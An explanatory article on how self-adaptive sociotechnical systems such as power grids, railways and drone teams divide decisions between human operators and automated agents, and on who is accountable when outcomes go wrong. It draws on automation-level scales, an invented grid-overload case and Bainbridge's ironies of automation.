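# Human operators and accountability in self-adaptive sociotechnical systems

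## What is a self-adaptive sociotechnical system?

A self-adaptive sociotechnical system is an arrangement of people, machines, organisations and rules in which the machines change their own behaviour while they run. Power grids, railways, data centres and hospitals are becoming systems of this kind. Software monitors the operation and works out what to change, then either makes the change or proposes it to the operator, the person on duty who supervises the system and can intervene. When a change turns out badly, it can be hard to say who should be held accountable, because several people and firms usually contributed to the decision and the software may choose its actions in a way that nobody wrote down.

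Engineers apply the term "self-adaptive sociotechnical system" to quite different workplaces. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a hospital emergency department where a robot registers patients and takes their vital signs, a planning system sets the order of treatment, and clinicians treat patients in that order. *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System* (2026) extends it to software development. The term combines two older ideas, one about work and one about computing.

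### People, machines and rules

A sociotechnical system consists of people, machines, organisations and rules that together do a job none of them does alone. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) defines it in nearly the same terms, and its co-authors include staff of European grid, railway and air traffic operators. A power grid shows why the definition has to be so wide. Generators produce the electricity and lines carry it, but the grid also depends on control-room engineers, the company that employs them, field crews, neighbouring grid companies, and operating rules that fix in advance who leads when a problem crosses a border.

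*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) distinguishes two forms of rule, regulation and regimentation. Regulation states what people ought to do and leaves compliance to them. In regimentation, engineers build the rule into a machine. An instruction to telephone the neighbouring control centre before switching a shared line is regulation, because an operator can skip the call and answer for it later. A device that automatically disconnects an overheating line is regimentation, because the operator has no choice once it acts.

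### Self-adaptation and self-optimisation

The computing half of the idea goes back to IBM, whose head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing" in a speech at Harvard in March 2001. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In October 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), written by two IBM researchers, set out the programme in more detail and described systems that manage themselves once an administrator has given them high-level objectives.

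Their programme had four parts. Self-configuration lets a new component install itself and fit in with the rest, self-healing finds and repairs faults, and self-protection defends against attacks and spreading failures. The fourth part, self-optimisation, was meant to let a system keep experimenting with its own settings to improve performance or cost. Database software of the time had hundreds of settings that few people knew how to adjust, and a change that helped one subsystem could have unexpected effects on the whole.

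A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while running, in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. A self-optimising system is a self-adaptive system that adjusts itself to improve a stated measure, such as cost or delay. For example, a server cluster that restarts a crashed machine is self-adaptive, and it is also self-optimising if it moves work around to cut the electricity bill.

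Companies already use such systems. In *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), 61 practitioners described a self-adaptive system they had worked with. They mainly used self-adaptation to improve performance, automate tasks, reconfigure systems and cope with a changing environment. They put little emphasis on uncertainty, a central concern of academic research. This difference matters for accountability because many of the hard cases arise when a system operates in conditions its designers did not foresee.

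### The MAPE-K loop

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) divides every self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the job that users care about, and the managing system monitors and adjusts it. In a power grid, the managed system is the grid itself, whose lines, switches and generators deliver electricity. The managing system deals with how well the grid does this, for instance with how much spare capacity and at what cost.

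The standard design for the managing system is the MAPE-K loop, which researchers at IBM introduced. The name stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge.

1. Monitor: the software collects measurements, such as the current on each line and the position of each switch, and organises them into a picture of the situation.
2. Analyse: it determines whether the situation calls for a change. A line above its limit does.
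3. Plan: it compares the available actions against the goals, selects one, and lays out the steps that take the grid from its present configuration to the new one.
4. Execute: it carries out those steps, for example by sending commands to switches.

The cycle then repeats, and the next round of monitoring picks up the effects of the last action. All four steps draw on the same store of knowledge, which on a grid would include a model of the network, the limit of each line and a forecast of demand. An error in this store can therefore affect every step. If the limit recorded for a line is wrong, the analysis may miss an overload and the plan may create one.

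### Why the boundary includes operators

Mahdavi Hezavehi defines a self-adaptive system as one that reaches its goals with little or no human intervention. Taken strictly, this definition puts the operator outside the system, as a kind of backup. Early research on self-adaptation took roughly this view. According to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), this research essentially limited people to supplying high-level goals.

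People in control rooms set the system's goals, and Kephart and Chess recognized that a self-managing system removes many small human errors but greatly magnifies the effect of a mistake in the goals. People also supply information that the software lacks. In the railway case that Mussi and colleagues describe, dispatchers check the software's rescheduling proposals against priorities and circumstances missing from its data. Operators approve or refuse actions, and they or their field crews often carry out the approved ones. Operators also correct the software. The grid assistant in the same paper is meant to learn continuously from their feedback. A description of the system that leaves these people out will misrepresent how it reaches its decisions.

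Some designs give people a formal role in the loop. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) adds human participation to each step. For example, the software alerts people to critical problems during analysis, and a person plans alongside the machine. Practitioners are warier of constant involvement, because a person who must take part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), a worldwide survey, lists the move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop among the main opportunities for companies and researchers to work together.

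With a human "in the loop", the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Software engineers often use "in the loop" more loosely, for anyone who performs part of the loop's work. The stricter meaning is more useful when something goes wrong, because it identifies a person whose approval the action required.

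Other work treats people and machines as one decision-making system. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) reviews three versions of this view and contrasts them with models of a single person working with a single machine, including the scales that grade automation from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is distributed cognition, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed from long observation of navigation aboard the US Navy ship USS *Palau*. Fixing the ship's position and course took ten people and their instruments, and none of them alone determined where the ship went. Hutchins concluded that the thinking was spread across the group and its tools.

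The second version comes from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety and human factors. They call people and machines working together a joint cognitive system, and they focus more on what the system does and how it stays in control than on how its parts communicate.

The third version, self-organisation, explains how many people and machines coordinate their work when events are too unpredictable for anyone to plan it in advance. Field researchers found, for example, that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers shift from a rigid formal hierarchy to flat, informal arrangements without central direction. In all three views, a single decision in a grid control room includes the software's proposal, the screen that displays it, the operator's memory of last week's maintenance and the call to a neighbouring control centre.

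Treating a control room as a joint cognitive system is a good way to explain why it performed well or badly, and the approach is based on detailed field studies. But a court cannot fine a joint cognitive system, so an investigator who has explained an outage this way still has to determine which people and companies are to blame.

### Learned agents

The planning step of the loop can follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as "if this line exceeds its limit, open that switch". It can instead use a learned agent, which is software that has learned how to choose actions from data or by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method. The agent, usually inside a simulator, receives a description of the grid's state, picks an action and gets back a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Designers might subtract points for every overloaded line and for every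 costly change to a power station's output. Over many simulated runs, an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings so that it more often picks actions that lead to a high total reward. This total is commonly r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. In practice, the policy is stored as a large set of numbers that few people could interpret.

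The developer, the organisation that builds or trains the agent, chooses the reward and the simulator but never writes down what the agent should do in a given situation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this leaves more uncertainty about the outputs than there is with traditional software. The uncertainty grows with scale because reinforcement learning still has difficulty with large networks, as Mussi and colleagues acknowledge.

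### An invented example

The following case is invented, though its timing follows a rule that Mussi and colleagues give for real grids.

A power line is carrying 108% of its limit. Current heats the line and makes the metal expand, so automatic protection will disconnect it in 12 minutes. A learned agent recommends a switching action that would change how the lines connect and redirect some of the current. The operator may accept, change or reject this recommendation. The switching takes 4 minutes, which leaves the operator 8 minutes to understand the proposal, check it as far as possible and choose. The operator accepts, a second line overloads, and 20,000 customers lose power.

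The developer is a software firm. The grid company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and employs the operator. The agent monitored, analysed and planned, but nothing happened until the operator agreed, so the operator was a human in the loop. Kephart and Chess foresaw in 2003 that automated functions would first gather information for administrators, then advise them, and only later act on smaller decisions themselves. This case matches the second stage.

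Refusing would also have been risky. Without another remedy, the first line would have disconnected at minute 12 and its current would have shifted onto other lines. The operator had to choose between risks with little time to compare them.

### Four senses of "responsible"

When people ask after the outage whether the operator was responsible, they may mean any of four things. These four senses of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and Porter and colleagues adapt them to AI. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about harm to civilians by military teams of people and AI, reproduces a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, with a plain question for each sense. The Declaration adds a fifth sense, which concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is.

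| Sense | Question | The operator in the power-line case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought the outage about? | Accepting the recommendation may be one cause among several. |
| Role | Whose job was it to do something? | Deciding on the recommendation was the operator's task. |
| Legal | Who must compensate or bear a penalty? | In a negligence claim, the operator must have breached a legal duty and so caused the loss. |
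| Moral | Who is a fit target of blame? | It depends on whether the operator could realistically have chosen otherwise and foreseen the overload. |

The answers can differ. For Porter and colleagues, anyone who was a cause of an event is causally responsible for it, even if they were not the main cause, so the developer and the grid company may qualify alongside the operator. They treat causal responsibility as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability, but never sufficient for either. The law does have an exception. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, and the usual example is an employer held liable for an employee's wrong.

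The agent itself can be a cause, and it can have tasks. Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise. On that assumption, only people and organisations can bear such responsibility, and there may be harms for which none of them meets the conditions for blame. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) and many others discuss this possibility as the "responsibility gap".

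Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Usage varies a good deal. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls the concept unsettled, and Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. Chopra and Singh focus entirely on the explanation and treat any penalty as a later step. In their example, a nurse gives a controlled drug without the required doctor's prescription because the patient's heart has stopped. The nurse must still explain what happened, even though the nurse may be praised for it.

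The grid company can also ask the operator why he or she accepted the recommendation, and the operator owes an answer whether or not blame or a lawsuit follows. A log of the click on "accept" would help, but it would not contain the operator's reasons, and Chopra and Singh regard such traceability as neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

People other than the operator also owe explanations, some of which are due earlier. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) observes that the uncertainties of a self-adaptive system may stay unknown until it runs, which tempts organisations to define accountability as a review after a failure. Such a review would naturally start with the operator's 8 minutes. But long before the alarm, the grid company decided to put the agent into the control room and the developer chose its reward and simulator, and someone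 could have asked for their reasons then.

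## How are decisions divided between operators and machines?

In the power-line case, the agent did most of the work, and the operator could only stop the switching by withholding approval. The grid company could instead have had the operator draw up the switching plan with the agent's help, or had the agent carry out its own plan while the operator watched. Each arrangement gives the operator different information, time and control, so it changes what anyone can reasonably ask of the operator after an outage.

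### A person at each step of the loop

*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) describes three jobs that people can do in a MAPE-K loop: reporting things that instruments miss, contributing to the decision, and carrying out the change. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) adds a human role to every step of the loop, using search-and-rescue drones as its example.

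| Step | What the operator can do | Authority this carries |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Report what the sensors miss, such as a fire near a line | Changes the software's picture of the grid, but does not select an action |
| Analyse | Judge whether an alarm calls for a response | Starts or stops the search for a remedy |
| Plan | Write a plan, choose among several, or edit or refuse one | Determines what should happen |
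| Execute | Switch by hand, approve a command, or interrupt one | Determines whether it does happen |
| Knowledge | Correct a line's recorded limit or change the priorities | Affects every later decision, often in ways the operator cannot foresee |

Authority at a late step is worth less if the operator had no part in the earlier ones. An operator who can only approve or refuse a plan depends on the software's measurements and its choice of plan. Cleland-Huang and colleagues also warn that people often act on stale data, because displays take time to refresh and people take time to think. For example, the load on a power line may have changed by the time the operator clicks "accept".

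### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who published it in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000. It has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
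4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The power-line agent is at level 5 if clicking "accept" sends the commands to the switches, and at level 4 if the operator has to open the switches one by one. The extra work at level 4 gives the operator more chances to notice a mistake, but it also takes more time.

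A single number for the level of automation omits a lot, because a system can automate one part of a job fully and another part hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore assigned separate levels to four stages of a job, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. These stages match the four steps of IBM's MAPE-K loop fairly closely, although they describe human information processing rather than software. In the power-line case, automation is high for the first two stages and lower for the decision, where the agent proposes an action and the operator decides whether to accept it.

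Regulators use coarser scales. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into levels in a concept paper. In Issue 2, as EASA summarises it, Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities, and Level 2 covers "human-AI teaming", including systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. The latest version, a proposed Issue 3 that EASA released for comment, explores Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human end user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. The power-line agent most resembles a Level 1 system, since it advises and the operator decides.

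Binding rules are less developed. EASA's formal proposal 2025-07 set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is still being explored.

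### Approval, veto and review afterwards

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves an action beforehand, has a limited time to veto it, or reviews it afterwards. These arrangements have different results when the operator does nothing. An action that needs approval is blocked, an action subject to veto goes ahead, and under later review a change already made stays in place.

All of these arrangements appear in plans for air traffic control, where supervisors split and merge sectors of airspace to keep controllers' workloads manageable. Mussi and colleagues describe a possible AI system for this task. At low levels of automation, supervisors would evaluate its recommendations, ask for explanations and adjust the result. Higher levels range from "management by consent", in which the AI acts only with a person's approval, to full automation, in which people can revise a change only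 after the system has made it.

Reviewing an action afterwards is most useful when someone can easily undo it. A supervisor who dislikes a new sector boundary can often redraw it, but a grid operator who finds that a switching action has overloaded a second line may have no time to reverse it before customers lose power.

Approval and veto both need a time limit. Mussi and colleagues call it the "Last Time To Decide" and define it as the deadline for an action's effect minus the time the action takes. In the power-line case, it falls at minute 8. If the system needs approval and the operator has not answered by then, the agent can no longer apply its remedy in time and the line disconnects. Requiring approval makes inaction the default, which is dangerous in this case, although many people consider approval the cautious choice because the machine cannot act alone.

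With a veto, the agent would start switching at minute 8 unless the operator objected. This removes the risk of a late answer but makes the outage harder to investigate. An operator who does not object may have agreed with the plan, missed the message or been busy with another alarm, and the log looks the same in each case. An approval at least records that the operator acted.

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, argue that having a person present does not by itself ensure control. Someone in the loop may lack the information or options needed to influence a decision. Someone on the loop may trust the system too much and rarely intervene, or trust it too little and intervene too often. They also describe a "human out of the loop" for situations in which people react too slowly to help, such as when a driver-assistance system takes over the car because a collision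 is imminent.

### Calculating when to involve a person

If people are sometimes helpful and sometimes too slow, the managing system could estimate which is more likely before it asks for help. Cámara and colleagues built a model that makes this estimate. Their example is software that collects sensor data from wind and solar power plants. When new devices join the network, the software may need another computer to handle them. It can activate one automatically or text a human operator to install one.

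The automatic method is faster, but it can only attach new devices to the new computer. An operator can also move existing devices, which makes better use of the equipment. In the model, automation adds 80 data requests per second to the system's capacity, and a successful operator adds 150. Each costs an extra dollar an hour. If the operator has not finished within 50 seconds, the system falls back on the automatic method.

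Three factors determine whether the operator is likely to succeed:

- Opportunity is whether the operator can do the task at all. The model requires the operator to be on site and not busy.
- Willingness covers passing conditions such as stress and fatigue. In the example it depends on stress alone, and equals (10 − stress) / 10 on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Capability covers lasting attributes, here the level of training on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.8 it counts as 1, below 0.4 it counts as a third of its value, and in between it counts as it stands.

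If the operator has the opportunity, the probability of success is willingness multiplied by capability. An operator with a training level of 0.7 and a stress level of 2 has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Training the operator to a level of 0.9 would raise the probability to 0.8.

Cámara and colleagues then treat the situation as a stochastic game, in which players take turns and chance affects the outcome of their moves. One player is the system, including its operator, and the other is the environment. Each turn, the system collects a score weighted 0.8 for performance and 0.2 for low cost. A program calculates the highest total score the system can guarantee whatever the environment does.

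When this calculation was repeated for many combinations of stress and training, the automatic method always scored 112.75, because an operator's condition cannot affect it. The method that tried the operator first averaged 114.66, and it scored above 140 with a fully trained and unstressed operator. It scored higher than the automatic method in about 45% of the combinations, but never when training was below 0.4, even with no stress. Choosing the better method for each combination gave an average of 118.17, about 5% more than automation alone.

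The 45% is a share of the points on a grid, and real operators would cluster in some parts of that grid, so it does not mean that a real system should call on its operators 45% of the time. The researchers chose the formulas for stress and training themselves and had yet to test them on people. The game is also simpler than its name implies, because the environment in this example only counts time. The model assumes that the operator shares the system's goals, and it covers only people who carry out a change. The operator in the power-line case judges a plan, and how well someone judges may depend on quite different things.

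Even so, the model is useful because applying it requires designers who rely on an operator as a safeguard to state how likely the operator is to be available, fit and trained. A company that cannot give rough figures for this has little basis for claiming that human approval makes its system safer.

### People and machines as a team

Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose a version of the MAPE-K loop in which the person and the machine monitor each other and can request help, which goes beyond choosing between them. Their earlier paper, *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, matched eight features of good teamwork to the steps of the loop. For example, the person should be able to see the machine's progress during monitoring and analysis, and redirect it during planning.

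For this to work, the software needs to estimate how busy the operator is. The drone system calculates a score from the number of drones in the air, recent alerts and the operator's response times. In the version the researchers tried, each drone adds 4 points. A new alert adds 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how critical it is, and these points shrink by 30% with each unit of time. Slow responses add more. One sample operator scored about 34. The researchers suggest that above a threshold, perhaps 60, a drone could stop asking for decisions and only report what it is doing. They have not validated the score in studies with people, and they consider the right threshold an open question.

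A drone follows a fixed procedure to request help from its operator. Suppose its camera detects what may be a drowning person. The software produces a confidence score, the probability that the object is a person, and a separate reliability score, which falls if the image is noisy or unlike the training data. If reliability is low, the drone alerts the operator, who watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If the operator does not answer within the waiting period, the system logs a "human failure to respond" and "responsibility reverts" to the drone.

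"Responsibility" here refers to a role, so only the task of deciding passes to the drone. The log entry lists the operator as the source of the failure, but the cause may be that the system sent several requests at once, so an investigator would also want the workload score from that moment.

The paper gives different accounts of what happens when a request goes unanswered. In a sample log, the drone waits and then decides to track the possible victim. In a more detailed diagram of the same kind of decision, the drone does not act without confirmation. Either default could be reasonable, but they lead to different results for a person in the water, and someone has to choose between them in advance.

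Trouble can also arise when a person and a machine both have authority and use it at the same time. Cleland-Huang and colleagues lost control of one of their own aircraft this way. When a low-battery warning appeared, the pilot switched to hover mode to land immediately. The same warning triggered the autopilot's instruction to return to base, so the aircraft climbed. The pilot overrode the autopilot but now had to land from a greater height, and the motors failed on the way down. Landing and returning to base were both sensible responses to a low battery, but the aircraft crashed because the design let each interrupt the other.

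In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A machine can often override a person in such conflicts because it can repeat its action faster than the person can respond. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, treats the difference in working speed between people and machines as one of the main obstacles to bringing people into feedback loops.

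### Alarms when confidence is low

On a power grid, an agent could handle routine cases and call the operator only when it is unsure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design by Antoine Marot and colleagues, in which the agent sends the operator an early alarm when it has low confidence in its actions. The alarm is meant to keep the operator in the loop. It would have helped in the power-line case, because the operator could have studied the part of the grid where trouble was likely before the 12 minutes began.

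The method depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its success rate. If it is 90% confident in each of a large set of actions, about 90% of them should work. An agent that is confident but wrong gives no warning, and such errors are most likely in conditions unlike those it was trained in. The drone system therefore keeps a separate reliability score.

Setting the threshold too high also has a drawback. Each alarm takes some of the operator's attention, and an operator who receives dozens an hour cannot study each one. To limit this load, the drone system ranks its alerts and holds back the lower-ranked ones when the screen is full. Someone has to choose the ranking, and the system may hold back an alert that turns out to be important.

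### Grids, railways and air traffic

Leyli-abadi and colleagues belong to AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic management. Their framework has three modes of interaction.

In "AI-assisted full human control", software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action. In "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act, so each needs information about what the other is doing. The AI may also offer specific advice for the person to accept, change or reject, which helps the person and the AI learn from each other. In "full AI-based control", the operator directs a set of simple automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in how they work. If something breaks, control has to fall back to a lower level of automation and a person must take over detailed control, which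 is demanding because operators can lose skills they rarely use.

The most concrete example comes from the power grid, where a tool called GridOptions already runs in a transmission company's control room and suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. It shows operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The researchers expect this to discourage operators from accepting advice too readily or ignoring it, but they report no measurements of either effect. They say the tool operates in a mode of full human control, and they want it to prove reliable before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

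A display of this kind suits decisions that people make hours in advance. An operator with 8 minutes left might need longer to compare four plans than to check one. The best division of work for tomorrow's congestion may therefore be wrong for an overload that has already begun, even in the same control room with the same staff.

Railway companies are exploring two arrangements, according to Mussi and colleagues. In the more automated one, software detects a delay, reschedules the trains and carries out the new schedule. Supervisors review its overall performance and adjust settings, such as which trains have priority or how long a delay must be before the software reacts. In the joint arrangement, dispatchers and software propose and check solutions together. Supervisors who only adjust settings strongly influence the whole railway but have very little influence over any one train. If a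 train gets a bad route, the supervisor may have contributed only by setting a priority rule months earlier.

Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how feasible human oversight is in practice, even though laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require it.

### Changing the division while the system runs

A fixed division of work will sometimes be wrong, because an operator who has plenty of time at 3 a.m. may have none during a storm. Variable autonomy means that people or software can adjust a running system to any level between full manual control and full automation. It is common in robotics, where one person may have to supervise many robots over an unreliable connection.

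According to Methnani and colleagues, a designer has to decide which aspects of autonomy can change (the actions the system may take alone, the number of tasks it has, or its access to information) and who can change them. The designer also has to decide whether the change comes in steps or continuously, and whether it happens before a problem, to prevent it, or afterwards, to correct it. Only the person can shift control in a "human-initiative" design, while in a "mixed-initiative" design the software can do so too, for instance when the operator does not respond or is under extreme stress.

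They argue that this makes accountability easier, because designers must write down who does what and when before they can build such a system. This is plausible, since designers of a system with a fixed level of automation can leave roles vague, whereas a procedure for handing over control has to name the person who receives it. But the paper doesn't test the claim with an experiment. Its example is the Apple Card, whose customer service staff could not explain why some women had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. An appeal against a credit limit can wait for the right member of staff, but an operator managing a power line may have only a few minutes to act.

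Variable autonomy also makes it harder to establish what powers the operator had, which is clear when the level of automation is fixed. An investigator needs a record of who held control at each moment, and the operator needs to know at the time who has it. Methnani and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that in high-risk situations a system should not assume that a person can take over immediately or will respond at all.

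In September 2026, Javier Cámara, the lead author of the 2015 model, took the idea a step further in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*. He proposes that a feedback loop should manage the whole organisation of the work. At any time t, the "configuration" consists of five things:

Cₜ = ⟨participants, roles, authority, information, verification⟩

Ordinary adaptation changes the product, in this case software. "Second-order" adaptation changes the configuration, following a rule based on the state of the project, the current configuration, the organisation's goals and knowledge, and new evidence. The system might bring in a specialist, reduce an AI agent's authority or order an independent check.

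Cámara tested the idea on a model of one programming task with four stages: exploring the problem, writing the code, verifying it and reviewing the result. At each stage, the controller could choose an option that used few resources, such as letting an agent work alone, or one that used more, such as consulting a person. The best choice depended on the task's risk and ambiguity and on the organisation's priorities. In some cases, the best choice in the model was to have a person walk through the code even after it had passed every technical check, because the aim was to maintain the team's understanding of its software. When saving resources mattered most, letting the agents work alone was sometimes good enough.

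All the probabilities and costs in the model are synthetic, so the results show that the idea is workable but don't estimate its benefits. The proposal also concerns software development, where there is usually time to call in another person. A control-room version might withdraw an operator's right to approve actions during a busy hour and restore it later. The operator would then be in the loop for some actions but not others, under a rule the company chose and the operator may never have seen.

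### Review or automate the power-line decision?

The grid company has to decide whether its agent should wait for the operator or act immediately. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose that automatic execution prevents an outage 92% of the time. With an operator's review, the figure is 97%, because the operator catches some bad recommendations. But this only holds if the review finishes within the 8 minutes. If it does not, the line disconnects and the attempt fails. Let q be the share of reviews that finish in time. Review then succeeds in 0.97 × q of cases, and it beats automation when

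0.97 × q > 0.92, or q > 0.92 / 0.97 ≈ 0.948.

Review therefore raises the success rate only if it finishes in time in more than about 94.8% of cases. An operator who is late once in 20 times is on time just often enough. One who is late once in 10 times brings the success rate down to 87.3%, so review can make the system less reliable even when it improves decisions.

Suppose instead that the agent acts when time runs out, and that this late action works 80% of the time, less than the usual 92% because the plan is by then 8 minutes old. Review is then worthwhile if more than (0.92 − 0.80) / (0.97 − 0.80), or about 71%, of reviews finish in time. What the agent does after a missed deadline can therefore matter more than the operator's speed.

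Low-confidence alarms further change the comparison between automatic execution and review. Suppose the agent flags a fifth of its recommendations as doubtful, and automatic execution succeeds for 70% of these and 97.5% of the others, still 92% overall. In both groups, review still succeeds 97% of the time if it finishes in time and fails if it is late.

| Policy | Success if 90% of reviews finish in time | Success if 99% finish in time |
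|---|---|---|
| Review every recommendation | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| Automate every recommendation | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Review only the flagged ones | 95.5% | 97.2% |

With these figures, reviewing only the doubtful cases is the best policy in both columns. The advantage depends entirely on the agent flagging the right cases. If its flags were random, the flagged cases would be no riskier than the rest, and the 94.8% threshold would apply to them too.

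The company would also struggle to obtain the figures. By a standard statistical calculation, it would need roughly 320 cases of each kind to have a good chance of telling a 92% success rate from a 97% one. Serious overloads may be too rare for that, so the company would probably rely on simulations, in which operators know that no customer will lose power. The 97% figure also assumes that operators check what they approve, but people tend to follow a machine's output when short of time.

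Because the formula uses averages, it may also overstate the benefit of review. Difficult cases probably take longest to review and also benefit most from it. If the late reviews are mostly the difficult ones, the operator finishes the easy cases, where review adds little, and runs out of time on the cases that needed it. The formula also counts every failure as equal, whether it cuts off 200 customers or 20,000, and ignores the other work that an operator neglects during a review.

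How decisions are divided between operators and machines affects who answers for the result. Suppose that a bad switching action causes an outage. If an operator reviewed and approved the action, that operator can expect to explain why. If the agent executed it automatically, no one approved that particular action, and the managers who allowed the agent to act alone and the developer who trained it would face the questions. If the agent acted because the operator ran out of time, all of them may have something to explain. A company could choose the policy with the highest success rate without agreeing on who must explain a failure, so it has to assign that duty separately before the agent goes into service.

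## How does the operator's job change?

Power-grid engineers still work out many decisions by hand. According to Mussi and colleagues, when a line is overloaded, engineers can reconnect lines, change the output of power stations, limit consumption or draw on batteries, and they check possible remedies in a simulator. They have few tools that propose a solution. A learned agent like the one in the power-line case takes over much of this work, and the engineer then supervises software that acts on the grid or recommends how to act.

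Supervision brings new tasks. Operators set goals and limits for the agent, such as the highest temperature it may allow in a server room. They judge its proposals, and they watch the agent as well as the process, because a grid can look healthy while the agent works from a faulty sensor reading. They correct the agent when it makes a mistake and take over when it fails. Operators may spend most of a shift watching, but taking over demands the most skill, and they can go months without doing it.

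### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to replace them. These designers make errors of their own, which can cause major problems once the plant is running. They also leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them.

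The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

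Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

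Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. In the power-line case, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. If the agent has been running the grid and the operator has not followed it closely, that time will run out before the operator understands what the grid is doing.

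Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong. They therefore need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they have had less practice because of automation, and the fault adds to their work.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Keeping a written log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

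Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible", arguing that if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them either.

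The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

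Her paper is a short review of earlier research, and it predates learned agents, which make one of her recommendations harder to follow. She advised that when operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. An operator who disagrees with a decision made by hand-written rules can trace it back to the step that seems wrong, but there are no such steps to trace when an agent's policy is a large set of numbers.

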